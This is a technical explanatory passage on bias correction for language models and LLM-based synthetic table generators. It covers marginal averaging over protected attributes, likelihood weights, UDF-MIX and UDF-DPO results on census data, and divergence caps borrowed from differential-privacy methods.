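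Li and colleagues write their marginal without a prompt, which is correct for their tables because those involve no separate task. If the prompt does contain a task, the formula must include $x$. Li and colleagues also note that a language model can generate the columns in any order, so generating income first would give the marginal in one run, assuming that the model's probabilities are consistent across orders.

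### Whose shares

The sum over values needs weights, and the example has so far used equal ones because the groups were equally common. If A makes up 80% of the population, the marginal becomes

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.72$$

With population shares, full correction lowers A's rate of yes by 8 points and raises B's by 32, and the overall rate stays at 0.72. With equal shares, A's rate falls by 20 points and B's rises by 20, and the overall rate falls to 0.6. Population shares also keep the output closer to the original model, at 0.084 bits compared with 0.129, because the closest single distribution for both groups is the average that weights each group by its share of the population. That doesn't make population shares fairer, since they bring everyone close to the majority's current treatment, which suits an employer who thinks that treatment is correct but not one who thinks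 it favours the majority.

It isn't obvious which population to use, because the shares of each sex or race can differ between the applicants for one job, the applicants to the whole firm and the country's residents. Li and colleagues use the model's own prior, which is how often their generator writes each sex or race at the start of a row. This prior reflects the training data and may not match the people the model is used on.

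Another choice is whether the weights depend on the applicant's record. Suppose that 80% of people with one record belong to group A and 80% of people with another belong to group B, and that for either record the model's probability is 0.8 when the group is given as A and 0.4 when it is given as B. Fixed equal weights give everyone 0.6. Weights equal to the group shares for each record give 0.72 for the first record and 0.48 for the second, although the model rates the two records identically when the group is specified.

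Insurance mathematicians have studied this problem in detail. Their "unawareness price" leaves out the customer's sex. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) rewrites it as an average of the prices for each sex, weighted by how likely each sex is given the customer's other details. The price therefore still depends on sex as inferred from those details, which *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) calls proxy discrimination. The "discrimination-free price" uses the same weights for every customer. According to *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025), these are typically each sex's share of the population or "another socially justified prior".

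Every pair of weights produces a common probability between 0.4 and 0.8. One could instead choose the desired result directly. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (Shrestha and Srinivasan, 2025) defines bias as any departure from a chosen target and retrains the model to match it. Its targets concern which sex a model associates with a profession, so they address the attributes a model assumes, not how it treats stated ones. For dental assistants, the target is either 50–50 or the real US split of 8% men and 92% women.

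With the equal target, retraining removed almost all the bias from three models that fill in blanks in sentences. With the real-world target, it removed 30% to 75% of the bias from those models and 50% to 62% from two Llama models that generate text. Before retraining, the Llama models showed no bias relative to equality but notable bias relative to reality, so whether they counted as biased depended on the target. People can openly debate an explicit target, whereas the marginal reflects whatever the model already does. But someone has to supply a target for every kind of question, which is feasible for the sex ratios of 225 professions and much less so for arbitrary prompts.

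### Weights from the model's likelihoods

Matton and colleagues derive the weights that give the most accurate predictions among those that ignore the stated attribute. Each value's weight should be its probability given the relevant content of the record, in the data that the model learned from. Nobody using a finished model can look this up, so they estimate it from the probability that the model assigns to each edited text. Writing $x_s$ for the prompt edited to state value $s$, and $L(x_s)$ for the product of its token probabilities,

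$$w_s = \frac{L(x_s)}{\sum_{s'} L(x_{s'})}$$

If the model assigns the A version of a prompt four times the probability of the B version, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the example's marginal is again 0.72.

These weights are optimal under three assumptions. The model's answer probabilities must be correct for its training data, its probability for a text must equal how often that text occurs in those data, and the edited versions must differ in probability only because of the attribute, not because of length, fluency or phrasing. The third assumption is easily violated, since an edit that adds a single token with probability 0.1 makes the text ten times less likely and reduces its weight accordingly.

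Using equal weights requires neither assumption. If the attribute and the rest of the record are independent among people with the same correct answer, changing the attribute shifts the log-odds of a yes by the same amount for everyone. Any fixed weights then rank people in the same order as the optimal weights, although the probabilities may be too high or too low.

The experiments used six open-weight models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. One task was to tell attorneys from paralegals in biographies, after training on data in which 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. The other was the maths grading task, where the opinion "I think this solution is incorrect" followed 95% of incorrect solutions and 5% of correct ones. The tests reversed both associations, on 582 biographies and 2,600 solutions. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher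 than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Calibration error is the average difference between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. For models trained on both the texts and the labels, the averages were:

| Method | AUROC, biographies | Calibration error, biographies | AUROC, maths | Calibration error, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.271 | 0.572 | 0.062 | 0.894 |
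| Meaningless inputs (contextual calibration) | 0.271 | 0.577 | 0.062 | 0.860 |
| Attribute removed from prompt | 0.919 | 0.079 | 0.659 | 0.312 |
| Every value, equal weights | 0.913 | 0.176 | 0.700 | 0.153 |
| Every value, likelihood weights | 0.930 | 0.051 | 0.745 | 0.141 |
| Retraining on balanced data | 0.938 | 0.067 | 0.688 | 0.132 |

Contextual calibration divides by the prompt-free probabilities instead of mixing them in, but it too applies one correction to every input, so the order of the inputs and the AUROC stay the same. Removing the attribute worked well for sex and less well for the user's opinion. The "unsure" wording, which the table omits, matched equal weights on AUROC but had a calibration error of 0.447.

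Likelihood weights even beat retraining on the maths task. Matton and colleagues suggest that the weights amount to a second prediction of the answer, because the model assigns a higher probability to a favourable opinion after a solution that looks right. When the attribute is sex, the same mechanism gives the female version's prediction more weight for a paralegal's biography. The insurance papers aim to exclude this kind of inference, so the most accurate weights are not necessarily the ones a fairness rule should use.

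Likelihood weights are also unreliable in models trained only on the labels, where the probabilities of texts and of answers no longer reflect the same data. In these models, AUROC on biographies was 0.814 with likelihood weights and 0.945 with equal weights. A combined method, Select-CTTA, uses likelihood weights only if three tests on unlabelled data detect no problems.

For models without any of this training, which are closest to ordinary use, the combined method always chose equal weights. Equal weights raised AUROC on biographies from 0.762 to 0.792, compared with 0.777 for out-of-context prompting. On maths, they raised AUROC from 0.113 to 0.609 and had a calibration error of 0.152, compared with 0.364 for likelihood weights. Equal weights therefore seem the safer default for an off-the-shelf model, though they are not always the most accurate choice.

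### Proxies in the rest of the prompt

Even a perfect marginal removes only the influence of what the program edits. A name, a school or a dialect left in $x$ can still reveal the group. Suppose that the marginal probability of yes is 0.7 for applicants from one school and 0.5 for those from another, and that 80% of A applicants but only 20% of B applicants went to the first. At $\lambda = 1$ the two groups' rates are

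$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.66 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.54$$

For any given record, the answer doesn't depend on the stated group, but the groups still differ by 12 points overall, so demographic parity fails. The gap is the same whether the first school teaches the job better or the model merely associates that school with A.

One response is to widen $s$ to include the proxies. Fairness tests already do this. According to *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), HELM, a broad benchmark of language models, varies names and switches between Standard American and African American English. For most jobs, changing the applicant's name removes no relevant information, but changing the school may remove part of their qualifications. Each addition to $s$ also moves the average closer to the one computed with no prompt.

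Removing proxies completely is probably unrealistic, judging by how much a model's answers reveal. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) predicted people's sex from the probabilities that a model gave to 28 occupations after reading their biographies. Their balanced accuracy was 87.7%, where guessing scores 50%. It was 99.6% when they also asked the model for the person's sex, which is unsurprising because the biographies contained pronouns. Using the model's answers about criminal defendants, whose records had the sex and race columns removed, they predicted race with a balanced accuracy of only 65.6%.

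### When the attribute is not recorded

If nobody has recorded an applicant's group, a program can still insert each possible group into the prompt and average the answers. But it can't compute the conditional distribution for the applicant's actual group, and averaging doesn't correct for proxies. Xian and colleagues' method instead aims for parity or equalized odds across a population. It works with closed models that return probabilities for their answers, and it needs the attribute only for a set of training examples.

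For each person, the program prompts the model to predict the answer, then to predict the person's attribute given each possible answer. A yes-or-no question therefore takes three runs. For example, the model predicts whether someone earns over $50,000, then predicts their sex, first assuming they do and then assuming they don't. The program combines the outputs into a joint probability for each pairing of group and answer, and corrects these probabilities with a simple statistical model fitted to the training examples. An existing fairness algorithm then uses the corrected probabilities to train a small classifier, without changing the language model.

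Xian and colleagues tested this on five datasets with three open-weight models and GPT-4o. The classifiers generally achieved better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than a baseline that mixes the uncorrected classifier with one that always gives the most common answer. That baseline is close to mixing in a distribution computed without the prompt, so the result is further evidence against that approach.

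Leaving out the question about the attribute worsened the results in nearly all cases. The exceptions came from three datasets. The model could barely predict race from the defendants' records, and the occupation probabilities for the biographies already revealed sex.

The method is most useful when labelled data are scarce. On census records with fewer than 1,000 training examples, classifiers trained on the model's four probabilities did better than those trained on the records' own columns (converted into 97 numerical features) or on the thousands of numbers inside the network. With more examples, the classifiers using the four probabilities stopped improving and the others overtook them, because four numbers can't capture everything in a record.

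## Learning a mixing weight for each group

Mixing the two distributions requires a value for $\lambda$. UDF-MIX gets this value from a small neural network, which Li and colleagues train while keeping the language model frozen. The network takes a person's group and the trade-off setting $\beta$ as inputs and outputs a weight between 0 and 1.

### From table rows to text

UDF-MIX builds on GReaT, a generator of synthetic tables that Borisov, Seßler and colleagues introduced in *Language Models are Realistic Tabular Data Generators* (2022). GReaT rewrites each row of a real table as a line of text, such as "Age is 39, Education is Bachelors, Gender is Male", and shuffles the columns within each line. It then fine-tunes a pretrained language model on these lines. The fine-tuned model writes new lines, which a program converts back into rows. Because of the shuffling, the model can start from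 any column, or from any set of values that a user supplies, and fill in the rest.

Li and colleagues divide the columns into three kinds. The *protected features* $s$ are the sensitive attributes, such as sex and race. The *advantaged features* $y$, such as income and education, should not depend on $s$. The remaining columns $z$, such as occupation or working hours, may vary freely between groups. The generator writes them in that order:

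$$p(s,y,z) = p(s)\,p(y|s)\,p(z|s,y)$$

UDF-MIX applies the mixing rule to the middle factor only, because that factor alone determines how income and education depend on sex and race.

Suppose the model has just written "Gender is Female" and a race, and the weight for that group is 0.7. With probability 0.7, the program has the model generate income and education from a fresh line that mentions neither sex nor race. Otherwise, the model generates them by continuing the original line. Either way, the model then writes the remaining columns from all four values. Li and colleagues report that UDF-MIX generates rows slightly more slowly than GReaT because of an "extra layer of randomness", which fits this procedure.

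Leaving the last factor unchanged limits the guarantee. Zero mutual information between sex and income makes the incomes in the table independent of sex, but people usually want such a table to train a predictor, whose predictions can still depend on sex. Suppose that 30% of the men and 30% of the women in a synthetic table have high incomes, and that 40% of the men but only 20% of the women are managers. Among managers of either sex, 60% have high incomes. Among everyone else, 10% of the men and 22.5% of the women do. A predictor that picks the more likely income level given occupation predicts high incomes only for managers, who make up 40% of the men and 20% of the women. The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because the predictor's input is occupation, not the income column.

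### How far the weight adapts

Li and colleagues call the method "adaptive" because the weight varies with the group and with $\beta$. It doesn't vary with the rest of the input. With two sexes and five races, the network has only ten possible weights at a given $\beta$, one for each group, so two women of the same race get the same weight. Making $\beta$ an input lets a user change the trade-off at generation time without retraining the network.

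In theory, giving a larger weight to groups with stronger bias should make little difference. Mixing reduces bias more in a more biased group, but it also moves that group's distribution further from the original, and the two effects nearly cancel. For small gaps they cancel completely, and every group's best weight is the $1/(1+\beta)$ derived earlier.

The cancellation is still close for large gaps. If three quarters of applicants in the hiring example are in group A, the marginal probability of yes is 0.7. Group B's distribution is then 0.277 bits from the marginal, more than seven times as far as group A's, which is 0.037 bits away. With $\beta = 1$, the weights that minimise the total loss are about 0.53 for B and 0.46 for A. Li and colleagues are right about the direction, but a single weight of 0.5 would do almost as well. They don't report the weights that their network learned or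 compare it with a fixed weight, so we can't tell from their experiments how much the learning contributes.

### Training on preferences

The text of the paper says that the network learns through *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method for training a language model on pairs of outputs of which one is preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate model to score answers and then trains the language model to score well. DPO skips the scoring model. If $w$ is the preferred output, $l$ the other one, $p$ the original model and $q$ the model in training, the loss for the pair is

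$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)} - \beta\log\frac{q(l)}{p(l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. At the start $q$ equals $p$, so the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Suppose that training doubles the probability of $w$ and halves that of $l$. At $\beta = 1$ the loss falls to 0.22, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it only falls to 0.63, so a small $\beta$ leaves a strong incentive to move further from the original model. Each update raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the other, and the update is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

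Human judges usually supply the preferences. Li and colleagues compute them from the model's own probabilities, using the reward

$$r(s,y) = -\log\frac{q(y|s)}{q(y)}$$

The reward is low when the attribute makes the outcome more likely. In the original hiring example, with equally common groups, a yes for an A applicant has a reward of $-\log_2(0.8/0.6)$, or −0.42, and a no has a reward of +1. For a B applicant, a yes scores +0.58 and a no −0.58. Rows that go against the model's bias therefore get higher rewards. The average reward over all rows is −0.125, which is minus the mutual information, so maximising it minimises the bias.

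Li and colleagues describe a high reward as a sign that attribute and outcome are "essentially independent". This is true of the average reward, which is at most zero, but not of single rows, where a reward of +1 comes from a strong dependence. Training indefinitely on the same pairs could therefore push the model past equality until it favoured B. Recomputing the rewards guards against this because they all approach zero as the gap closes.

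### UDF-DPO, the fine-tuned variant

UDF-DPO applies this training to the language model itself, so it isn't an inference-time method. In each round, the current model generates a set of rows and a program computes the reward of each. The program pairs rows at random and keeps the pairs whose rewards differ by more than a threshold $\delta$, with the higher-reward row as the preferred one. DPO on these pairs updates the model, which generates the rows for the next round.

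The appendix prints the reward in this algorithm without its minus sign. As printed, the algorithm would reward the most stereotypical rows and increase the bias. The results show that bias decreases, so the missing sign is presumably a misprint.

A second discrepancy is in the training penalty for departing from the original model. Li and colleagues measure the departure as $D(p\,\|\,q)$, the direction that singles out the marginal in Proposition 4.1, but the ordinary DPO loss corresponds to $D(q\,\|\,p)$. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) shows that using $D(p\,\|\,q)$ requires a different loss, with $-\beta\,p/q$ in place of $\beta\log(q/p)$. Li and colleagues mention no such change. *Beyond Reverse KL* also links $D(q\,\|\,p)$ to less varied output, which is a drawback for synthetic tables because rare kinds of people may drop out of them.

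Unlike UDF-MIX, UDF-DPO can alter the overall distribution of incomes and how often each group appears. Li and colleagues suggest that this flexibility explains why it "generally performs better". But UDF-DPO could also eliminate the mutual information between sex and income by generating only men, and only the penalty for departing from the original model discourages this. UDF-MIX cannot drop a group in this way because it always keeps each group's original share.

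### Algorithm 1

For UDF-MIX, the appendix describes a more direct procedure than preference pairs. Algorithm 1 starts with the frozen language model, an untrained weight network and a set of values of $\beta$. Each iteration has four steps:

1. For each value of $\beta$, the network outputs a weight for every group.
2. The program blends the marginal and conditional distributions with these weights.
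3. It computes the loss $I_q + \beta D(p\,\|\,q)$ for each value of $\beta$ and averages the losses.
4. It adjusts the network to lower the average.

Li and colleagues sampled 1,000 values of $\beta$, found a range from 0 to 50 sufficient, and trained for eight epochs, or passes through the data. They trained on rows from the generator, so the size of the original table doesn't affect the amount of work.

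The main text and the appendix therefore give different losses, and the choice between them affects the learned weights. Minimising the loss in Algorithm 1 should give weights near $1/(1+\beta)$, which is 0.91, 0.5 and 0.09 for the three values of $\beta$ in the experiments. With preference pairs, raising $\lambda$ makes the preferred rows more likely and the others less likely at any $\beta$, so the loss keeps falling until $\lambda$ reaches 1 or too few pairs exceed the threshold. The learned weights could then be high at every $\beta$.

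Because of this training, the label "inference-time" needs some qualification. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) classes both UDF-MIX and UDF-DPO as "training time fairness control", which is accurate for UDF-DPO. UDF-MIX doesn't change the language model's weights, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that its network must be retrained for every dataset and every generator.

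### Results on census data

Li and colleagues used GReaT with GPT-2 as the generator and tested on three datasets. The main one, Adult, contains US census records, with sex and race as protected features and income and education as advantaged ones. They trained a small neural network on each synthetic table to predict one advantaged feature, then measured its accuracy and bias. Below, the *parity gap* is the departure from demographic parity, and the *odds gap* is the largest difference between groups in true-positive or false-positive rates.

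The comparison includes three fair generators that are generative adversarial networks rather than language models. In these, one network produces artificial rows and another tries to tell them from real ones. *DECAF* (van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) builds a causal model of the data into the generator, so that it produces each column from the columns that cause it. Li and colleagues used a variant aimed at demographic parity, DECAF-DP, along with the earlier FairGAN and the later TabFairGAN. These three were set up to remove only the link between sex and income, while the second task, predicting from the same tables whether someone's education goes beyond high school, tests for bias by race.

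| Source of training table | Accuracy, income | Mutual information, income | Parity gap, income | Odds gap, income | Accuracy, education | Parity gap, education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 84.12 | 2.52 | 19.78 | 11.17 | 69.79 | 7.31 |
| GReaT | 84.32 | 7.01 | 17.29 | 19.76 | 67.63 | 7.12 |
| DECAF-DP | 75.95 | 0.04 | 1.12 | 2.40 | 57.47 | 9.34 |
| TabFairGAN | 80.59 | 0.01 | 4.22 | 19.28 | 68.40 | 8.14 |
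| FairGAN | 75.70 | 0.02 | 6.28 | 10.27 | 44.39 | 22.91 |
| UDF-DPO, β = 0.1 | 76.44 | 0.30 | 1.39 | 2.64 | 66.34 | 1.97 |
| UDF-DPO, β = 1 | 81.71 | 1.20 | 9.02 | 5.73 | 65.33 | 5.38 |
| UDF-DPO, β = 10 | 82.01 | 1.45 | 9.21 | 5.78 | 66.43 | 8.25 |
| UDF-MIX, β = 0.1 | 82.08 | 0.02 | 5.99 | 11.84 | 66.29 | 3.35 |
| UDF-MIX, β = 1 | 81.96 | 0.10 | 5.54 | 10.90 | 65.67 | 7.99 |
| UDF-MIX, β = 10 | 81.94 | 0.29 | 7.48 | 7.56 | 66.63 | 3.47 |

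At $\beta = 0.1$, the setting that cut the parity gap by two-thirds, UDF-MIX also cuts the odds gap by 40% compared with GReaT and lowers the accuracy of income predictions by 2.24 points. This loss is somewhat larger than it looks, because always predicting an income of $50,000 or less is already right for about 76% of the people in Adult. GReaT is about 8 points more accurate than that, and UDF-MIX loses roughly a quarter of this advantage.

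On equalized odds, UDF-MIX does slightly worse than real data at $\beta = 0.1$, with a gap of 11.84 against 11.17 for a predictor trained on the real table. The gap was 19.76 with GReaT alone, the generator UDF-MIX uses, so at this setting UDF-MIX mostly reverses the increase that GReaT introduced. Its parity gap is well below that of real data, as expected from a method that targets parity.

The mutual information figures are harder to trust. GReaT's value is almost three times that of real data, although its parity gap is smaller. With a yes-or-no prediction and two sexes, both measures depend on how often the prediction is yes for each sex and on each sex's share of the data, so they normally rise and fall together. They can diverge if the overall rate of yes predictions changes a lot, but Li and colleagues don't report that rate. The parity gap seems the safer measure of the improvement.

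DECAF-DP achieves much smaller gaps than UDF-MIX on income, but its accuracy of 75.95 is no better than that of the constant answer. It still ranks people by income about as well as UDF-MIX at $\beta = 0.1$, with an AUROC of 86.79 compared with 86.39. A different cut-off between yes and no might recover some of the accuracy, though perhaps with a larger gap. UDF-DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ has similar accuracy and gaps but a lower AUROC of 81.69.

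Neither of Li and colleagues' two methods is clearly better than the other on income. UDF-DPO at $\beta = 10$ and UDF-MIX at $\beta = 0.1$ both have about 82% accuracy, but UDF-MIX has the smaller parity gap (5.99 against 9.21) and UDF-DPO has the smaller odds gap (5.78 against 11.84). UDF-DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ is the better choice for someone who wants the smallest gaps and will accept much lower accuracy.

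### The effect of β

A larger $\beta$ should preserve more accuracy and leave more bias. For UDF-MIX on income, accuracy barely changes with $\beta$, staying between 81.94 and 82.08. As $\beta$ increases, the parity gap goes from 5.99 to 5.54 to 7.48, and the odds gap falls instead of rising. On education, the parity gap goes from 3.35 to 7.99 to 3.47, and the middle setting leaves more bias than GReaT did. Variation between runs is large enough to explain part of this: the reported spread is 4.94 for the odds gap on income at $\beta = 0.1$ and 2.51 for the parity gap on education at $\beta = 10$.

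The effect is also larger than expected. At $\beta = 10$, Algorithm 1 should produce a weight near 0.09, which would leave about 91% of the gap between the groups' incomes in the table. If the predictor's gap shrank in proportion, it would fall from 17.29 to about 15.7, but the measured value is 7.48. Uneven coverage of $\beta$ in training can't easily explain this. If the 1,000 values were spread evenly between 0 and 50, only about 2% of them were at or below 1, and the many large ones should have pulled the weights down. It seems more likely that the network learned high weights at every setting, which the preference loss could cause. This is a guess without the learned weights, but users shouldn't rely on $\beta$ for fine control.

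UDF-DPO responds more regularly to $\beta$. Its mutual information and both gaps increase with $\beta$ on income and education, though at $\beta = 10$ its parity gap on education is 8.25, higher than GReaT's 7.12.

### Other tasks and datasets

The education task supports Li and colleagues' main argument for treating all protected and advantaged features together. DECAF-DP, which had the smallest parity gap on income, has a larger gap on education than GReaT, and its accuracy drops by 10 points. UDF-MIX at $\beta = 0.1$ cuts the parity gap by more than half and loses 1.34 points of accuracy, with no extra training for the second task. The baselines might also have done well if Li and colleagues had retrained them for race and education. They object to the work retraining takes, but that argument is stronger for tables with many features than for Adult, where two protected and two advantaged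 features make only four pairs.

The protected features in the second dataset, Student Performance, are age, sex, and the mother's and father's jobs. The advantaged features are grades from two periods of the school year. For first-period grades, Li and colleagues report that UDF-MIX at $\beta = 0.1$ cuts the parity gap from 7.02 to 5.26, while accuracy falls from 85.23 to 78.31. This trade-off is much worse than on Adult, since accuracy falls by about 7 points and the parity gap by less than 2. UDF-DPO at the same setting keeps accuracy at 82.70 but only cuts the gap to 6.51.

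Second-period grades are the one case in which UDF-MIX responds to $\beta$ as intended on every measure:

| Second-period grades | Accuracy | Mutual information | Parity gap | Odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GReaT | 94.31 | 4.51 | 8.24 | 9.41 |
| DECAF-DP | 72.19 | 2.01 | 5.81 | 6.14 |
| UDF-MIX, β = 0.1 | 89.01 | 2.04 | 5.73 | 6.21 |
| UDF-MIX, β = 1 | 90.32 | 2.42 | 6.14 | 7.31 |
| UDF-MIX, β = 10 | 91.21 | 3.04 | 7.32 | 7.71 |

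DECAF-DP is about as fair here as UDF-MIX at $\beta = 0.1$, even though it was set up for first-period grades. The two grades are presumably similar enough for one correction to work for both. However, DECAF-DP's accuracy is 17 points lower, so UDF-MIX still has the better combination of fairness and accuracy.

The third dataset, Credit Approval, adds little evidence. For predictions of approval, the UDF-MIX results at $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 10$ are identical to the Adult income results, almost certainly because of a copying error. For employment status, with sex as the protected feature, UDF-MIX at $\beta = 0.1$ reduces the parity gap from 28.98 to 12.97 and accuracy from 95.96 to 89.23. Accuracy then drops to 71.14 at $\beta = 1$ and returns to exactly 89.23 at $\beta = 10$, another sign that $\beta$ isn't a smooth control.

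### Filling in missing values

UDF-MIX does badly at imputation, the task of filling gaps in an existing table. Li and colleagues hid each value in the Adult table with probability 0.4 and had the generators restore it. GReaT restored 60.08% of the categorical values correctly, while UDF-MIX restored between 47.28% and 47.68%, depending on $\beta$. For numerical values, the typical error was 15.12 with GReaT and about 16 with UDF-MIX at the two larger values of $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ it was 39.87, with a standard deviation of 41.29 over five repetitions, so at least one repetition must have had a very large error.

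The fixed order of generation is a likely cause. When a row is missing a person's income but includes their occupation, a good guess at the income should use the occupation. UDF-MIX generates income before occupation, basing it on either the protected features or nothing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives up some of the model's flexibility, and that tasks like imputation benefit from that flexibility.

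UDF-MIX also gains little fairness in exchange. Mutual information between the protected and advantaged features falls from 18.56 with GReaT to between 14.89 and 15.38. No method can remove all the bias, because 36% of rows already contain both sex and income, leaving neither to fill in. UDF-DPO at $\beta = 1$ achieves 15.31 while restoring 62.63% of the categorical values, more than GReaT, so it is clearly the better method for this task. Li and colleagues also report imputation results for Credit Approval, but these are nearly identical to the Adult results, down to the second decimal, so they don't count as independent evidence.

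### Training time and the trade-off analysis

Training the UDF-MIX weight network took 65 seconds, compared with 400 seconds for UDF-DPO. The difference grows when a user wants several trade-offs, because UDF-DPO needs separate training for each value of $\beta$. Training it for the three settings in the experiments would take about 20 minutes, while one UDF-MIX network covers them all. Neither training time is a serious obstacle with a model as small as GPT-2, and the time saved is useful only if changing $\beta$ has a predictable effect.

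The appendix compares both methods with the three adversarial generators and concludes that the two methods balance usefulness and fairness better on the second task of each dataset. The largest gains it reports on Adult, 21.95 points of accuracy and 23.95 points of AUROC, are over FairGAN, whose predictor was right only 44% of the time on a yes-or-no question. TabFairGAN is a stronger baseline. On education, UDF-MIX at $\beta = 0.1$ is 2.11 points less accurate than TabFairGAN, but its parity gap is 4.79 points smaller. On income, the task TabFairGAN was set up for, UDF-MIX is 1.49 points more accurate, but its parity gap is 1.77 points larger.

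Several labels in this analysis are wrong. The caption gives $\beta = 1$, but the numbers match the results for $\beta = 0.1$. The two methods are swapped for Credit Approval, so the largest AUROC gain, 28.11 points, is listed under UDF-DPO instead of UDF-MIX.

Better generators than GPT-2 now exist. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026) credits recent diffusion models, which produce data by gradually removing noise, with closing most of the gap in quality between generated and real tables. To improve fairness, it draws the protected attribute uniformly when generating rows, which makes each group equally common. But this alone doesn't equalize outcomes, since the two groups in the hiring example are equally common and their chances of an interview differ by 40 percentage points.

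A diffusion model that can generate incomes both with and without a stated sex could use the same coin toss as UDF-MIX. Learning the weight would be harder, because one would have to estimate the probability of each outcome, which Algorithm 1 requires.

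## Choosing the weight for each input while the model runs

UDF-MIX gives two women of the same race the same weight, even if stating their sex moves the model's answer by 40 points in one case and not at all in the other. A program can instead compute a weight for each input from its conditional and marginal distributions, without training. The simplest method caps the distance between the blend and the marginal and uses the smallest $\lambda$ that satisfies the cap.

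### Capping the distance from the marginal

One version of the cap limits the ratio between each answer's probability in the blend and its marginal probability:

$$e^{-c} \le \frac{q(y|x,s)}{p(y|x)} \le e^{c} \quad \text{for every answer } y$$

With $c = 0.2$, every ratio must lie between 0.819 and 1.221. The marginal in the hiring example is 0.6 for yes and 0.4 for no, so the probability of no must lie between 0.327 and 0.489. Group A's original 0.2 is too low. A weight of about 0.64 raises it to 0.327, which lowers the probability of yes to about 0.67. Group B's original 0.6 is too high. A weight of about 0.56 lowers it to 0.489, which raises the probability of yes to about 0.51. The answer no determines the weight for both groups because it is less likely than yes in the marginal, so the same shift in probability changes its ratio more.

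This version has an exact solution. If $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest ratios of conditional to marginal probability, then

$$1-\lambda = \min\left(1,\ \frac{e^{c}-1}{r_{\max}-1},\ \frac{1-e^{-c}}{1-r_{\min}}\right)$$

For group A the ratios are 1.333 and 0.5, and the last term is the smallest, at 0.363. If an input's two distributions already agree, it satisfies the cap without blending, so $\lambda = 0$.

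The cap also limits the difference between groups. If both groups' probabilities are within a factor of $e^{c}$ of the marginal, they are within a factor of $e^{2c}$ of each other, which is 1.49 here. The gap in the probability of yes falls from 40 points to 16, and at this setting it can't exceed 20 points on any prompt. A cap of 0.11 would keep each group's probability of a yes above 80% of the other's for the same record, which is the ratio in the four-fifths rule. A fixed weight can't guarantee this, because it removes the same share of every gap, however large.

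A cap can leave small gaps uncorrected. Around the same average of 0.6, a cap of 0.2 allows any gap of up to 14.5 points. The racial gaps that Gao and colleagues measured in hiring decisions were about 3 points at most. If the underlying probabilities differ by a similar amount, the cap has to be below about 0.04 to have any effect, whereas a fixed weight of 0.6 would shrink a 3-point gap to 1.2 points. An employer who screens thousands of applicants may care more about a small consistent bias than about a few large ones.

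Like a fixed weight, the cap may not change the decisions of a program that always chooses the likelier answer. If the marginal probability is 0.5 and the groups' probabilities start at 0.7 and 0.3, a cap of 0.2 moves them only to 0.59 and 0.41, so the decisions stay the same.

### PMixED and DP-Fusion

The cap comes from work on *differential privacy*, a guarantee that adding or removing a piece of private data barely changes the probabilities of a program's outputs. *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) uses the cap to protect training data, in a method called PMixED. The researchers split a private collection of text into 80 parts and fine-tune a copy of GPT-2 on each. For every token, the program picks a few copies at random and blends each one's distribution with that of a public model not trained on the private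 text, giving each copy as much weight as the cap allows. It then averages the blends and draws the token from the result.

On Wikipedia articles, PMixED had a perplexity of 31.95. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The public model scored 38.63 and a fine-tuned model with no privacy protection scored 25.11, so PMixED kept about half the benefit of fine-tuning.

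*DP-FUSION* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to private information in the prompt. It runs one model on a document twice, once with the sensitive words and once with placeholders replacing them, then blends the two distributions at each token. Both papers use $\lambda$ for the weight on the private side, the opposite of the convention here.

Both methods measure distance with the *Rényi divergence*, which has an adjustable order $\alpha > 1$:

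$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_y Q(y)\left(\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The logarithm is natural. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the formula approaches KL divergence. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio, which gives the version of the cap in the worked example. DP-Fusion uses $\alpha = 2$ and requires the divergence to be at most $c$ in both directions, from blend to baseline and from baseline to blend. (The papers write $\alpha\beta$ for $c$; their $\beta$ has nothing to do with the trade-off setting in UDF-MIX.)

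With the marginal as the baseline, a cap of 0.01 at this order would reduce the gap in the hiring example to about 10 points, and a cap of 0.1 would leave about 30. Any cap above 0.22 would have no effect, because both groups' original distributions satisfy it.

### The search and the guarantee

DP-Fusion finds the weight by bisection. It tries $\lambda = 0.5$, checks the result against the cap, keeps the half of the range that contains the boundary, and repeats until the range is narrower than 0.0001. This takes 14 steps and no further runs of the model.

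Bisection requires the divergence to rise steadily as the blend moves away from the baseline. Thareja and colleagues prove that it does. Let $w = 1-\lambda$, and let $r$ be the ratio of the conditional probability to the baseline probability $m$. The sum inside the logarithm is then $\sum_y m\,(1+w(r-1))^{\alpha}$, and its derivative with respect to $w$ is

$$\alpha\sum_y m\,\bigl(1+w(r-1)\bigr)^{\alpha-1}(r-1)$$

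Both factors after $m$ increase with $r$, so the average of their product is at least the product of their averages. That product is zero because the average of $r-1$ is zero, so the derivative is never negative. The divergence from blend to baseline therefore never decreases as $w$ increases. The divergence from baseline to blend never decreases either, because it is convex in $w$ and starts at its minimum of zero.

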